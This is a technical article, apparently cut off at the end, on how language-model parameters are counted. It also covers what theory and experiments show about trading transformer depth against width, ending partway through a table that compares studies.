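Developers of small models often tie the input and output tables, as OpenAI did in GPT-2. In *MobileLLM*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this on a model with 30 layers of width 512 and a vocabulary of about 32,000. Tying reduced the parameter count from 135 million to 119 million, and average accuracy on eight common-sense tests fell from 44.8% to 44.6%. With two more layers, the model had 125 million parameters and scored 45.0%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but removing 16 million weights did no obvious harm.

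Sharing may have a drawback in larger models, where it also saves a smaller share of the weights. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that, in a model of about a billion parameters with a shared table, about 70% of the training signal reaching the table over the first 1,000 steps came from its output role. The finished table resembled an ordinary output table more than an input table, and the early layers seemed to contribute less to the prediction. The study had only one training run per setting, and later layers may compensate for the early ones. Consistent with this drawback, Alibaba's Qwen3 models use shared tables up to 4 billion parameters and separate ones from 8 billion.

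A smaller vocabulary is another option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Index SLM Technical Report* that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can take up more than 30% of the memory of a model with a billion parameters. They used 65,029 tokens for their own model, Index-1.9B.

Table weights can improve a model, though. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports an experiment with tables that have rows for short sequences of tokens as well as for single tokens. The designers kept the total parameter count fixed by removing experts as they enlarged the tables. Loss was lowest when these tables held about 25% of all the parameters.

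### Why one model can have several sizes

The most common reason two parameter counts for the same model differ is that one includes the vocabulary tables and the other doesn't. EleutherAI used to call its smallest Pythia model 19M, after the 18.9 million weights outside the tables. In January 2023 it switched to total counts and renamed the model 70M. The download site's automatic counter shows a third figure, 95.6 million. The extra 25.2 million matches six arrays of 2,048 × 2,048 entries, one for each layer. These arrays are probably masks that stop a token from attending to later ones, and training never changes them.

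Some parameter counts include only one of a model's two embedding tables. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), a comparison of small language models, lists Pythia-14m at 7.6 million parameters, with 6.4 million in embeddings and 1.2 million elsewhere. Adding a second table of 6.4 million gives 14.0 million, so the figure in the name almost certainly includes both tables. The same paper groups models by total size and notes that two models with about 32 million parameters each have 21 million and 12 million outside the embeddings.

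The parameters of the 12-layer nanochat model can reasonably be counted in three ways: 84.9 million in its blocks, 110 million with the output table, and 286 million in total. Its developer has used the last two. The earlier page *d20_435m_seed1* names each model in the set by the count for its blocks and output table, while later pages use the total, so the label for the 20-layer models changed from 435M to 897M although the models stayed the same size. An older 20-layer nanochat model of the same width has 561 million parameters in total because its only tables are the input and output tables.

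The choice of parameter count also affects figures calculated from it. jkminder trained the 12-layer model on 200 tokens per parameter, using the count of 110 million. Counting all 286 million parameters gives only 77 tokens per parameter. Comparing this ratio with another model's would be misleading unless both models' parameters were counted the same way.

Some developers still leave the vocabulary tables out of the parameter count in a model's name. Index-1.9B has 36 layers of width 2,048 and a gated feed-forward width of 5,888, so its blocks contain 1.91 billion weights. Two separate vocabulary tables would bring the total to 2.17 billion. Rounding causes smaller disagreements. The largest GPT-2 model has 1,557,611,200 parameters. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives its size as 1.5B, as OpenAI did, while Karpathy's nanochat page gives 1.6B.

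### How to read "1M" or "100M"

A quoted size of "1M" can't be the total for a model with an ordinary vocabulary. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, a single embedding table has more than a million weights at a width of just 20. Either the figure leaves out the embedding tables, or the model has a very small vocabulary, such as the 256 possible values of a byte. If the figure leaves them out, the model might have two layers of width 204, and one embedding table for GPT-2's vocabulary would bring the total to 11.3 million parameters.

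"100M" is more ambiguous because several quite different models fit the label. The table below shows what it can mean for a standard 12-layer transformer.

| What "100M" includes | Width | Weights in the blocks | Weights in the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only | 833 | 100 million | Not included |
| Blocks and one table, V = 50,257 | 677 | 66 million | 34 million |
| Blocks and two tables, V = 50,257 | 554 | 44 million | 56 million |
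| Blocks and one table, V = 262,144 | 324 | 15 million | 85 million |

A reader can tell these cases apart from the depth, width, vocabulary size and number of tables, which the configuration files of most open models include. Without those details, the reader knows only that a 12-layer "100M" model has somewhere between 15 million and 100 million weights in its layers.

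## What has been proved about depth and width

Theorists have proved that, for some functions, a plain deep network needs exponentially fewer parameters than a plain shallow one. They have also proved related limits on shallow transformers. Nearly all of these proofs concern what a network could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find.

### One hidden layer is enough if it is wide enough

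A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy, a property called universal approximation. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, trace the result to Cybenko, who proved it in 1989 for S-shaped activation functions. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues showed that it holds for any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

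In a simple case, each unit switches from 0 to 1 at a chosen point. The inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into m equal intervals, and one unit switches on at the start of each, with an output weight that brings the total to the target function's value there. If the target's slope is never steeper than C, the error is at most C/m. For a function with a slope never steeper than 1, 100 units are therefore enough to keep the error within 0.01.

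The same approach becomes impractical with many inputs, because the number of units grows with the number of cells in a grid over all possible inputs. For a digit image of 784 pixels, splitting each pixel's range into just two parts gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Many functions need far fewer units than a full grid would require. In 1993, Barron identified a class of functions for which the squared error of a network with one hidden layer of m units falls at least as fast as 1/m. Universal approximation guarantees that a wide enough network exists, but the number of weights needed depends on the function and on the shape of the network.

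With unlimited depth, a ReLU network with n inputs and one output can approximate every continuous function if its hidden layers have n + 1 units, but not if they are narrower.

Between these extremes, depth and width can often replace each other. Kohler and Langer (2021) gave two constructions that approximate a smooth function equally well. One has few layers and a width that grows as Mⁿ, where a larger M means higher accuracy. The other has a fixed width and a depth that grows as Mⁿ. If all the layers are fully connected, the parameter count grows with the square of width but only in proportion to depth, so the deep version has roughly the square root of the wide version's parameter count. The constructions only show that these sizes are sufficient, and a better-designed wide network might need fewer parameters.

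### A function with 1,024 pieces

The tent function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as the input goes from ½ to 1. Two ReLU units produce it exactly:

tent(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) fed the output of one tent function into another. Each straight piece of the first tent covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so it passes over both slopes of the second tent and becomes two pieces. Two tents in a row give four pieces, three give eight and ten give 1,024.

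Ten layers of two units can do this, because each layer's weights can include the factors 2 and −4 from the layer before. The first layer has 4 parameters, the other nine have 6 each, and the output has 3, for a total of 61.

With one hidden layer, each ReLU unit can add only one bend to the graph. A function with 1,024 straight pieces has 1,023 bends, so it needs at least 1,023 units. Each unit has an input weight, a bias and an output weight, so the network has at least 3,070 parameters, including the output bias. Networks of intermediate depth can share the ten folds evenly between their layers:

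| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 or more | about 3,070 |
| 2 | 32 | 1,153 |
| 5 | 4 | 93 |
| 10 | 2 | 61 |

Most of the saving in parameters comes from the first few extra layers. The gap between the deepest and shallowest networks grows quickly as the function gets more complicated, because each extra fold adds 6 parameters to the deepest network and doubles the size of the shallowest. With 20 folds, the deepest network has 121 parameters, while the network with a single hidden layer has over 3.1 million.

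The shallow network still does poorly when only an approximation is required. If 1,024 equally spaced points are labeled alternately 0 and 1, the ten-layer network classifies them all correctly. By Telgarsky's counting argument, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which has 301 parameters, misclassifies at least 20% of them.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. For every whole number k, there is a function that a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but any network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units, while a 20-layer network needs more than a million to get closer than that. Telgarsky proved this by counting how often a function can cross the value ½, which increases by addition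 when units are added to a layer and by multiplication when layers are added.

Few practical problems look like the tent example. After ten folds, the function goes between 0 and 1 each time the input moves by 1/1,024. Eldan and Shamir avoided such steep functions in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015). They found functions of many inputs that a network with two hidden layers can approximate at a moderate width, while a network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The steepness of these functions grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

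Such results are much harder to prove for greater depths. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving similar limits on networks of depth six or more would also settle hard questions about threshold circuits, an older mathematical model of computation. The lack of such proofs for well-behaved functions is therefore only weak evidence that depth stops helping.

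### Why copying a pattern takes two layers

In the induction task, a model has to find the previous time the current token appeared and output the token that came after it. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again, the correct output is "Curie". Language models use this kind of copying to continue names and phrases that appeared earlier in a text.

Two attention layers solve the task. In the first layer, every position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of that token, so the position of "Curie" now also contains "Marie". In the second layer, the later "Marie" attends to the position that stored "Marie" and copies the original token there, "Curie". *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, without any feed-forward parts.

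In a one-layer transformer, the last position has to search before any earlier position has recorded what came before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) based a proof on this problem in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They imagined that Alice has a list of k bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least k bits.

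Sanford and colleagues then wrote Alice's list and Bob's choice as a single text of n = 2k + 1 tokens, in which the induction task's answer at the last position is the bit Bob wants. A one-layer model combines the earlier tokens by a weighted average. Alice can therefore summarize all her tokens, for each attention head, with one average vector and one number for their total weight. If a small one-layer model solved the task, this short summary would be enough for Bob, which is impossible. It follows that

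heads × width × bits of precision ≥ a constant × n

where the width is that of each head. A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only as the logarithm of n.

This limit is weak at ordinary text lengths. GPT-2 small's 12 heads have a combined width of 768, so at 16 bits per number Alice's message could hold about 12,000 bits. A full GPT-2 context of 1,024 tokens requires only about 500 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single layer of GPT-2 small's width. Training experiments are better evidence for short texts. Sanford and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bietti and colleagues, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

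Small one-layer transformers can't check whether brackets nest correctly in long texts, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a similar result for one step of searching a graph with N nodes. One layer must bring on the order of N² bits to the output position, but with two layers, about N log N bits per layer are enough. This result concerns width and precision and doesn't establish a difference in parameter count.

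Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit on transformers with more than one layer. The task is a chain of L lookups, where each answer determines the next lookup. A transformer with L + 1 layers can do it with very few parameters, but with L layers the required size grows as a power of the text's length. This was the first such proof for multi-layer models that did not rely on an unproved conjecture. However, the exponent is so small that, for two layers and a million tokens, the theorem rules out only models whose heads × head width × bits is below about 1.06, and every real model exceeds that.

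### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the text

Some tasks need more layers as the text gets longer, but only a few more each time the length doubles. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied two such tasks in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. The first is recognizing a regular language, which means reading a string while tracking which of a fixed number of states a system is in. The second is deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

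To find paths, the model first records which pairs of points have a direct link. In each later round, it records a path from A to C if it already has one from A to B and one from B to C. The maximum length of the paths it finds doubles each round, from one link to two, then four, then eight, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of points. For strings, the model merges the effects of neighbouring stretches of text in much the same way.

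These constructions give explicit numbers of layers:

| Task | Layers that suffice | With 32 layers | With 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular language, string of n tokens | 4 × log₂ n + 5 | 64 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| Path between two points, graph of n points | 2 × log₂ n + 18 | 128 points | 2.1 billion points |

The logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. The second row doesn't show that the input must also contain n³ blank tokens as working space, which is 2.1 million tokens for 128 points.

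Extra width is a poor substitute for extra depth. A transformer whose depth is fixed and whose width grows only as a power of the text's length can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can also solve. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reaches the same limit. Most complexity theorists believe that the hardest forms of Merrill and Sabharwal's two problems lie outside TC⁰, but this was still a conjecture when they published their paper.

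Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on a hard regular language. The input is a series of rearrangements of five objects, and after each one the model must give the combined result so far. They trained every model on 100 million sequences and recorded the last position at which its accuracy was still at least 95%, taking the best of several runs. One set of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. The results fit two simple formulas:

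layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

length = 7.2 × log₂(width) − 41.7

Doubling the length a model can follow takes about five more layers, while doubling its width adds only about seven tokens to that length. By the rule 12 × L × d², a model with 24 layers of width 512 and one with 6 layers of width 1,024 each have about 75 million weights in their blocks. By the formulas, the deep one can follow about 310 rearrangements and the wide one about 30. The second formula was fitted to only four widths, but a slightly inaccurate fit would not explain a tenfold difference.

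### Writing out the steps

A model can also do more sequential computation by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, a method called chain of thought. Each token requires another pass through the layers, so a 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens has run 32,000 layers in sequence, with no additional weights.

In theory, a transformer with few layers can solve problems that need long chains of reasoning if it has room to write out its steps. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Li and colleagues that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit of T logic gates if it writes T steps. Chen and colleagues showed that one layer is enough for their chain of L lookups if the model writes down each answer.

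Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer still can't solve anything outside TC⁰ if the number of steps it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The same logarithmic growth in layers is enough to solve the string and path problems. An extra layer can update every position in the text at once, whereas a written step adds one token.

### When a transformer becomes too deep for its width

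None of these results gives the best depth and width for a fixed number of weights. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) tried to find them in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*. They argued that extra layers help a transformer greatly up to a depth that depends on its width, beyond which depth loses its clear advantage.

The proof splits the input tokens into two equal groups, A and B, and uses a measure called separation rank. This is the smallest number of terms needed to write the network's output as a sum in which each term is a function of A multiplied by a function of B. For example, if A contains only the number a and B only the number b, then a × b has rank 1, a + b has rank 2, and (a + b)² has rank 3. With a higher rank, the output can depend on the two groups together in more complicated ways.

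An attention layer multiplies queries, keys and values, which all come from the same input. Its output therefore contains products of three input values. The next layer multiplies three of these outputs, for products of nine values, and after L layers the products contain 3ᴸ. The width limits how many different products the network can keep apart, which gives two cases:

- If L is below log₃ d, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly as 3ᴸ × log d. An extra layer roughly triples it, while extra width hardly changes it. A shallower network would need an enormous width to match.
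- If L is above log₃ d, the logarithm of the rank lies roughly between ½ × L × d and 2 × L × d, so doubling the depth has about the same effect as doubling the width.

In the second case, depth and width aren't quite equal per parameter, because doubling the width results in twice as many weights as doubling the depth. So at a fixed parameter count, L × d grows with the square root of the depth. But the upper limit is four times the lower one, so the theorem can't be used to rank two networks of equal size unless one is more than about 16 times as deep as the other.

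To make the proof possible, Levine and colleagues removed the ReLU, the softmax and the normalization steps from the network. Without the ReLU, the feed-forward matrices, which hold two-thirds of a standard block's weights, merge into the attention matrices. The researchers defended this by citing an experiment in which a model did all its attention steps before its feed-forward steps. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.82, compared with 18.63 for the normal order. This suggests that the order matters little, but it doesn't show that a model can do without the feed-forward steps.

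### Tests at 6 to 48 layers

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary transformers with nothing removed. They trained models with 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 48 layers, at sizes from one million to 600 million parameters. They used a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens to keep the embedding tables' share of the weights small. They repeated 11 of the training runs three times each, and the loss was stable to the third digit.

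At each depth, they looked for the size at which the next deeper design started to win. Among small models, the deeper of two equal-sized networks was no better and sometimes worse. The theory had not predicted that extra depth could do harm. Among larger models, the deeper network had the lower loss. The width at which the change happened followed this formula closely:

ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555 × L

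They took this line as the best shape for each depth. Together with the parameter formula 12 × L × d², it gives a best size of about 13 million weights for 12 layers and 98 million for 24.

The constants in this formula come from the experiments, not the theorem. According to the theorem, the critical width triples with every layer, so GPT-3's width of 12,288 would reach its limit at fewer than nine layers. In the experiments, an extra layer raised the critical width by less than 6%. The theorem correctly predicted that the best depth would grow with the logarithm of the width, but its rate was wrong by a factor of about 20.

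Levine and colleagues then extended the line to the models that OpenAI had described in its GPT-3 paper, and to a model with a trillion parameters:

| Parameters | Layers and width as trained | Best layers and width by the fit | Best aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 × 768 | 23 × 555 | 24 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 42 × 1,550 | 37 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 54 × 3,150 | 58 |
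| 13 billion | 40 × 5,140 | 60 × 4,200 | 70 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 96 × 12,288 | 80 × 13,500 | 169 |
| 1 trillion | None | 95 × 30,100 | 317 |

By this estimate, OpenAI made its smaller models too shallow and GPT-3 itself too deep. The fit also implies that large models should grow mostly in width, so no single aspect ratio is best at every size. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded earlier in 2020 that shape mattered little.

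The forecast is for a model with a trillion parameters, about 1,700 times larger than the biggest model in the experiments. Levine and colleagues put the uncertainty at around 20% of the model's size, assuming that the same trend continues up to that size.

### What developers built instead

Developers have not built the model in the last row. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but only 61 layers of width 7,168, less than a quarter of the forecast width. Like most models of its size, it is a mixture of experts. It uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, so it isn't obvious whether to put that number or the total into the formula. The table below gives results with both counts for four models.

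| Model | Layers and width as built | Best by total parameters | Best by active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 × 16,384 | 87 × 19,700 | Same, as all are active |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 × 7,168 | 91 × 24,800 | 68 × 6,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 61 × 7,168 | 95 × 30,100 | 67 × 6,300 |
| Solar Open | 48 × 4,096 | 76 × 10,500 | 58 × 3,900 |

The three mixtures of experts are far narrower than the formula recommends for their total size but fairly close to what it recommends for their active size. The match with active size may be a coincidence, since the formula comes from models without experts. The formula applies directly only to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta made much deeper and narrower than recommended. Developers also choose shapes to suit their hardware, so none of these models proves the recommendations wrong, but they do show that developers can build very strong models without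 following them.

### What training can find

A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it, and the tent example is an extreme case. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that standard training algorithms can't learn a version of Telgarsky's function, even in networks deep enough to represent it. Shallow networks can barely do better than guessing on this function, and the property that makes it so hard for them also prevents deep ones from learning it. Gradient descent would be unlikely to find the 61 parameters of the ten-layer network, even though they are easy to write down by hand.

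For other tasks, the theory matches training well. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, trained models needed 4.8 extra layers for each doubling of length, close to the 4 in the hand-built solution. There is no general rule for telling when theory and training will match. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, calls linking such proofs to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge.

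Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) analyzed training mathematically in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*. Their model, which has attention layers without the softmax, infers a linear rule from input-output examples in its prompt and applies it to a new input. After training, each layer performs roughly one step of gradient descent on those examples.

Whether depth helped depended on the training data. When prompts were long and their inputs all had the same statistical pattern, one layer did as well as many. Training had stored the pattern in the weights, so the model failed when the pattern changed. When the pattern varied from prompt to prompt, the model had to learn a general method, and more layers reduced the loss even with unlimited examples.

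In the varied case, depth and width make separate contributions to the loss:

loss ≈ a × d^(−νβ) + b × L^(−β) + terms for training time and prompt length

Here a and b are constants, ν measures how quickly the variation in the data falls off from the most important direction to less important ones, and β measures how much of the answer depends on the less important ones. Extra width can reduce only the first term, and extra depth only the second. Computation is used best when the two terms are similar in size, so L should grow in proportion to d^ν. If ν is 1, the best aspect ratio is the same at every size. If ν is 2, a network twice as wide should have four times as many layers.

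This contradicts the rule of Levine and colleagues, in which doubling the width calls for only about 12 more layers at any size. The two groups measured different things in different simplified networks. Bordelon and colleagues studied only linear problems in detail, though they found that depth also helped in models with ordinary softmax attention. If they are right that the best shape depends on the data, a formula fitted to ordinary text may not hold for a model trained mainly on mathematics or code.

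## Experiments that train equal-sized models of different shapes

When researchers train transformers of equal size but different shape, moderately deep models usually beat both very shallow models and extremely deep, narrow ones. Their losses mostly differ by a few percent. Some researchers conclude that depth helps and others that it hurts, but many of them tested different ranges of shapes, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

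### How to compare shapes at equal size

The experimenter picks a number of weights and several depths, then calculates the width each depth requires. Quadrupling the number of layers halves the width, so the aspect ratio falls to an eighth. For example, networks with 6 layers of width 2,048, 24 layers of width 1,024 and 96 layers of width 512 all have 302 million weights in their blocks, but their aspect ratios are 341, 43 and 5.

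Each model trains on the same number of tokens from the same collection of text, so training each one takes about the same number of operations. The experimenter then compares their losses on new text or their benchmark scores.

Small differences can be due to chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, trained the same 24-layer model twice and got losses of 2.420 and 2.426. For a smaller model, the two losses differed by 0.009. Most studies of shape train each model only once, so a gap of less than about 0.01 nats between two shapes is weak evidence that one is better.

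### Kaplan's 3%

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kaplan and colleagues held the number of weights fixed while varying depth and width together and, in separate tests, the feed-forward width and the number of attention heads. Their models normally trained for 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through their collection of text. The loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. The six-layer model of width 4,288 had a loss within 3% of the 48-layer model's, although its ratio of width to depth was more than 20 times as high.

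Kaplan and colleagues concluded that performance depends strongly on size and only weakly on shape. Their models ranged from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, and over such a range the effect of size is bound to dominate. For a developer who has already settled on a size, though, 3% is not so small, because loss also falls slowly as models grow. Their fitted formula is

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

so doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by only 5%. Lowering it by 3% takes about 1.48 times as many weights. If the six-layer model's loss was the full 3% higher, it did about as well as a normally shaped model with a third fewer weights.

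The researchers used the same formula to correct for small differences in size, such as the one between the six-layer and 48-layer models. They also suggested that depth might matter so little because deep transformers behave like collections of shallower ones, as other researchers had proposed for deep image-recognition networks.

### How vocabulary tables can imitate an effect of depth

The result depends on excluding the vocabulary tables from the parameter count. At the same total size, a shallower model is wider, so its vocabulary table is larger and fewer parameters are left for its blocks.

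Take two models with 10 million parameters each, including one table for GPT-2's vocabulary:

| Layers | Width | Weights in the table | Weights in the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 183 | 9.2 million | 0.8 million |
| 24 | 118 | 6.0 million | 4.0 million |

The 24-layer model has five times as many weights in its blocks. Its loss should be about 12% lower according to Kaplan's formula, even though the formula has no term for depth.

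*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) shows the same effect in real models. A model with 8 layers of width 1,024 had a loss of 3.406, and one with 2 layers of width 1,536 had a loss of 3.558. Their total sizes are close, at 204 and 212 million parameters, but the two-layer model has only 57 million weights in its blocks, compared with 101 million in the other. Kaplan's formula predicts a 4.5% higher loss from that difference alone, which matches the actual gap. The exact match is luck, since the formula comes from other models and other data, but it leaves little of the gap for depth to explain.

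### Evidence that depth helps

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a particular task. According to McLeish and colleagues, *Scale Efficiently*, a 2021 study by Tay and colleagues, found that a model's shape strongly affected its performance after fine-tuning but not its loss on ordinary text beforehand. The deeper and narrower models did better on the new tasks. If that is right, Kaplan's experiment could not have detected the main benefit of depth, because it measured only that loss.

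Liu and colleagues found that greater depth helped very small models. They trained 19 models for phones, nine with about 125 million parameters and ten with about 350 million, on 250 billion tokens each. Most earlier models of the smaller size had 12 layers. Models with 30 or even 42 layers did significantly better than 12-layer models on six of eight common-sense benchmarks, and their advantage was larger on a test of factual questions and a test of reading comprehension.

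With a gated feed-forward part, the original design of 12 layers of width 768 averaged 43.9% on the common-sense benchmarks. A design with 30 layers of width 512 and 135 million parameters averaged 44.8%. A gain of 0.9 points between two models would be weak evidence by itself, but the trend across all 19 models makes chance a less likely explanation.

Li and colleagues ran a simpler test before they chose the shape of Index-1.9B. They trained a 36-layer model and a 9-layer model, each with 1.01 billion weights outside the vocabulary tables. By the short formula, the widths would be about 1,530 and 3,060. The 36-layer model consistently had the higher average score on six benchmarks, and Index-1.9B also has 36 layers. With only two models, the test couldn't show at what depth adding layers stops helping, and Li and colleagues left that question open.

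McLeish and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They trained their 22 models on 350 billion tokens each, in groups of about 50 million, 100 million, 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. The billion-parameter group had three shapes:

| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1,280 | 36 |
| 18 | 1,792 | 100 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 320 |

The deeper the model, the higher its average benchmark score after about the same number of training operations. The same pattern appeared in the 500-million-parameter group, whose models had 7 to 45 layers, and in the 2-billion-parameter group, whose models had 12 to 50. Among the models with at least 500 million parameters, the deeper ones also had lower loss on each of four collections of web text.

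Other studies suggest that the benefit of depth is limited. Petty and colleagues (2024) tested small models on compositional tasks, which require combining familiar words and structures in new ways. Deeper models did better, but each additional layer helped less than the one before. McLeish and colleagues cite this study as evidence that depth has diminishing returns in models with fewer than 400 million parameters. They also mention a 2022 study by Brown and colleagues in which shallow models sometimes beat deep ones of the same size.

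Google compared a deep and a wide version of its Gemma 2 model, each with 9 billion parameters, and found the deep one slightly better across benchmarks. McLeish and colleagues point out that Google gave few details of the experiment.

### Evidence that too much depth hurts

Ouyang and colleagues mainly tested a design that runs the same blocks more than once, but they also trained ten ordinary transformers for comparison. Five had about 374 million parameters and five had about 778 million, and the models ranged from 16 to 64 layers. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 7.5 billion tokens at the smaller size and 15.6 billion at the larger.

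| Layers | Width, 374M | Aspect ratio | Loss | Width, 778M | Aspect ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,216 | 76 | 2.422 | 1,856 | 116 | 2.260 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 43 | 2.420 | 1,536 | 64 | 2.244 |
| 32 | 896 | 28 | 2.440 | 1,344 | 42 | 2.247 |
| 48 | 768 | 16 | 2.454 | 1,088 | 23 | 2.264 |
| 64 | 640 | 10 | 2.496 | 960 | 15 | 2.279 |

The 24-layer models had the lowest loss at both sizes, 374 million and 778 million parameters. Their leads over the 16-layer model at the smaller size and the 32-layer model at the larger size were too small to be meaningful. The 64-layer models were clearly worse, by 0.076 nats at the smaller size and 0.035 nats at the larger.

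The larger of these penalties is 3.1% of the loss, about the same as the gap that Kaplan and colleagues used to illustrate how little shape matters. For the 24-layer shape, doubling both the parameters and the data lowered the loss by 0.176 nats, and the penalty for the 64-layer shape at the smaller size was over two-fifths of that reduction.

The penalty may have been smaller in the larger models because their 64 layers were also wider. The penalties match aspect ratio more closely than number of layers. The model with a ratio of 16 at 374 million parameters and the one with a ratio of 15 at 778 million were each 0.035 nats worse than the best model of their size. Those with ratios of 28 and 23 were both 0.020 worse. Ten runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that 64 layers are too many only for a model this narrow.

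### The Depth Delusion

Fahim and Karim make a much stronger claim. They argue that every width has a critical depth, roughly

critical depth = 2.43 × ln(width)

and that layers beyond it raise the loss even though they add parameters. By this formula, GPT-3 should have had about 23 layers instead of 96. Their explanation is that the training signal weakens as it passes back from the last layer to the first, so the early layers of a deep network barely learn. They trained 30 models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In their main comparison, a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 had a loss of 2.298 and one with 64 layers of width 2,816 had a loss of 2.417.

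The 64-layer model is 7% smaller, with 6.38 billion parameters instead of 6.86 billion. By Kaplan's formula, that would account for only about 0.013 of the 0.119-nat difference in loss. The learning rate is a more serious problem. Fahim and Karim used the same peak rate, 0.0003, for every shape and tried other rates only on 16-layer models, where doubling the rate raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.15. A poorly chosen rate can therefore raise the loss by almost as much as the gap at 7 billion parameters, and they did not test whether 0.0003 suited the 64-layer model.

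They also trained each model only once. Their margins of error come from fluctuations near the end of that single run, so the margins don't measure how much the result would change in a repeat run with different random numbers.

The records of the experiment don't agree with each other:

- One table gives the 64-layer model a width of 2,816 and another gives 2,896, with the same loss. By the second table it is larger than the 32-layer model, not smaller.
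- The second table also lists a model with 12 layers of width 4,096 at 1.04 billion parameters. The blocks alone would have 2.4 billion.
- The stated batch of 262,144 tokens and the 67,026 steps in the log make 17.6 billion training tokens, but the paper claims up to 140 billion for its large models. A batch eight times as large would explain the difference, but the paper mentions no such batch.

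Even if every reported loss is correct, the results don't fit the formula. At all three sizes, the best model was deeper than the paper's practical advice allows. The best model with 1 billion parameters had 24 layers, while the formula's limit for its width is 18. At 3 billion parameters, the best model had 40 layers, over twice its limit of 19. At 7 billion, the better of the two models had 32 layers, and its limit was 20.

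The small models provide little evidence about critical depth. At a fixed width of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. Fahim and Karim treat the rise at 24 layers as direct confirmation of a critical depth of 15. But the loss at 32 layers was almost as low as at 16, even though the formula predicts a larger penalty at 32 layers than at 24. Chance, or a learning rate that suited one depth better than another, seems at least as good an explanation.

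The theory has gaps too. To show that the training signal fades, Fahim and Karim derive an upper limit on its strength in early layers, but that limit grows with distance from the output, so the signal could fade, stay constant or get stronger without exceeding it. They did measure fading in real models, but after 1,000 training steps, when the learning rate was only halfway through its initial 2,000-step rise. They also conclude that width should grow much faster than depth as computing budgets increase, but their derivation leaves out the penalty for excess depth. The predicted loss therefore depends only on total size and training data, and does not favor any shape.

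The paper is therefore weak evidence that 64 layers are too many for a 7-billion-parameter model, and it gives no good reason to think that GPT-3 was four times too deep. Its models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters are more useful. In both groups, the loss fell and then rose as depth increased, which fits the results of Ouyang and colleagues.

### The comparisons side by side

The table below compares pairs of specific shapes. Each shape is given as layers × width, with the aspect ratio in brackets. The sizes for Kaplan and colleagues and for Li and colleagues exclude the vocabulary tables.

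| Study | Size | Deeper model | Shallower model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.3–1.5B | 48 × 1,600 (33) | 6 × 4,288 (715) | Deeper, by at most 3% of loss |
| Liu and colleagues | About 125M | 30 × 512 (17) | 12 × 768 (64) | Deeper, by 0.9 benchmark points |
| Li and colleagues | 1.01B | 36 × about 1,530 (42) | 9 × about 3,060 (340) | Deeper, on benchmarks |
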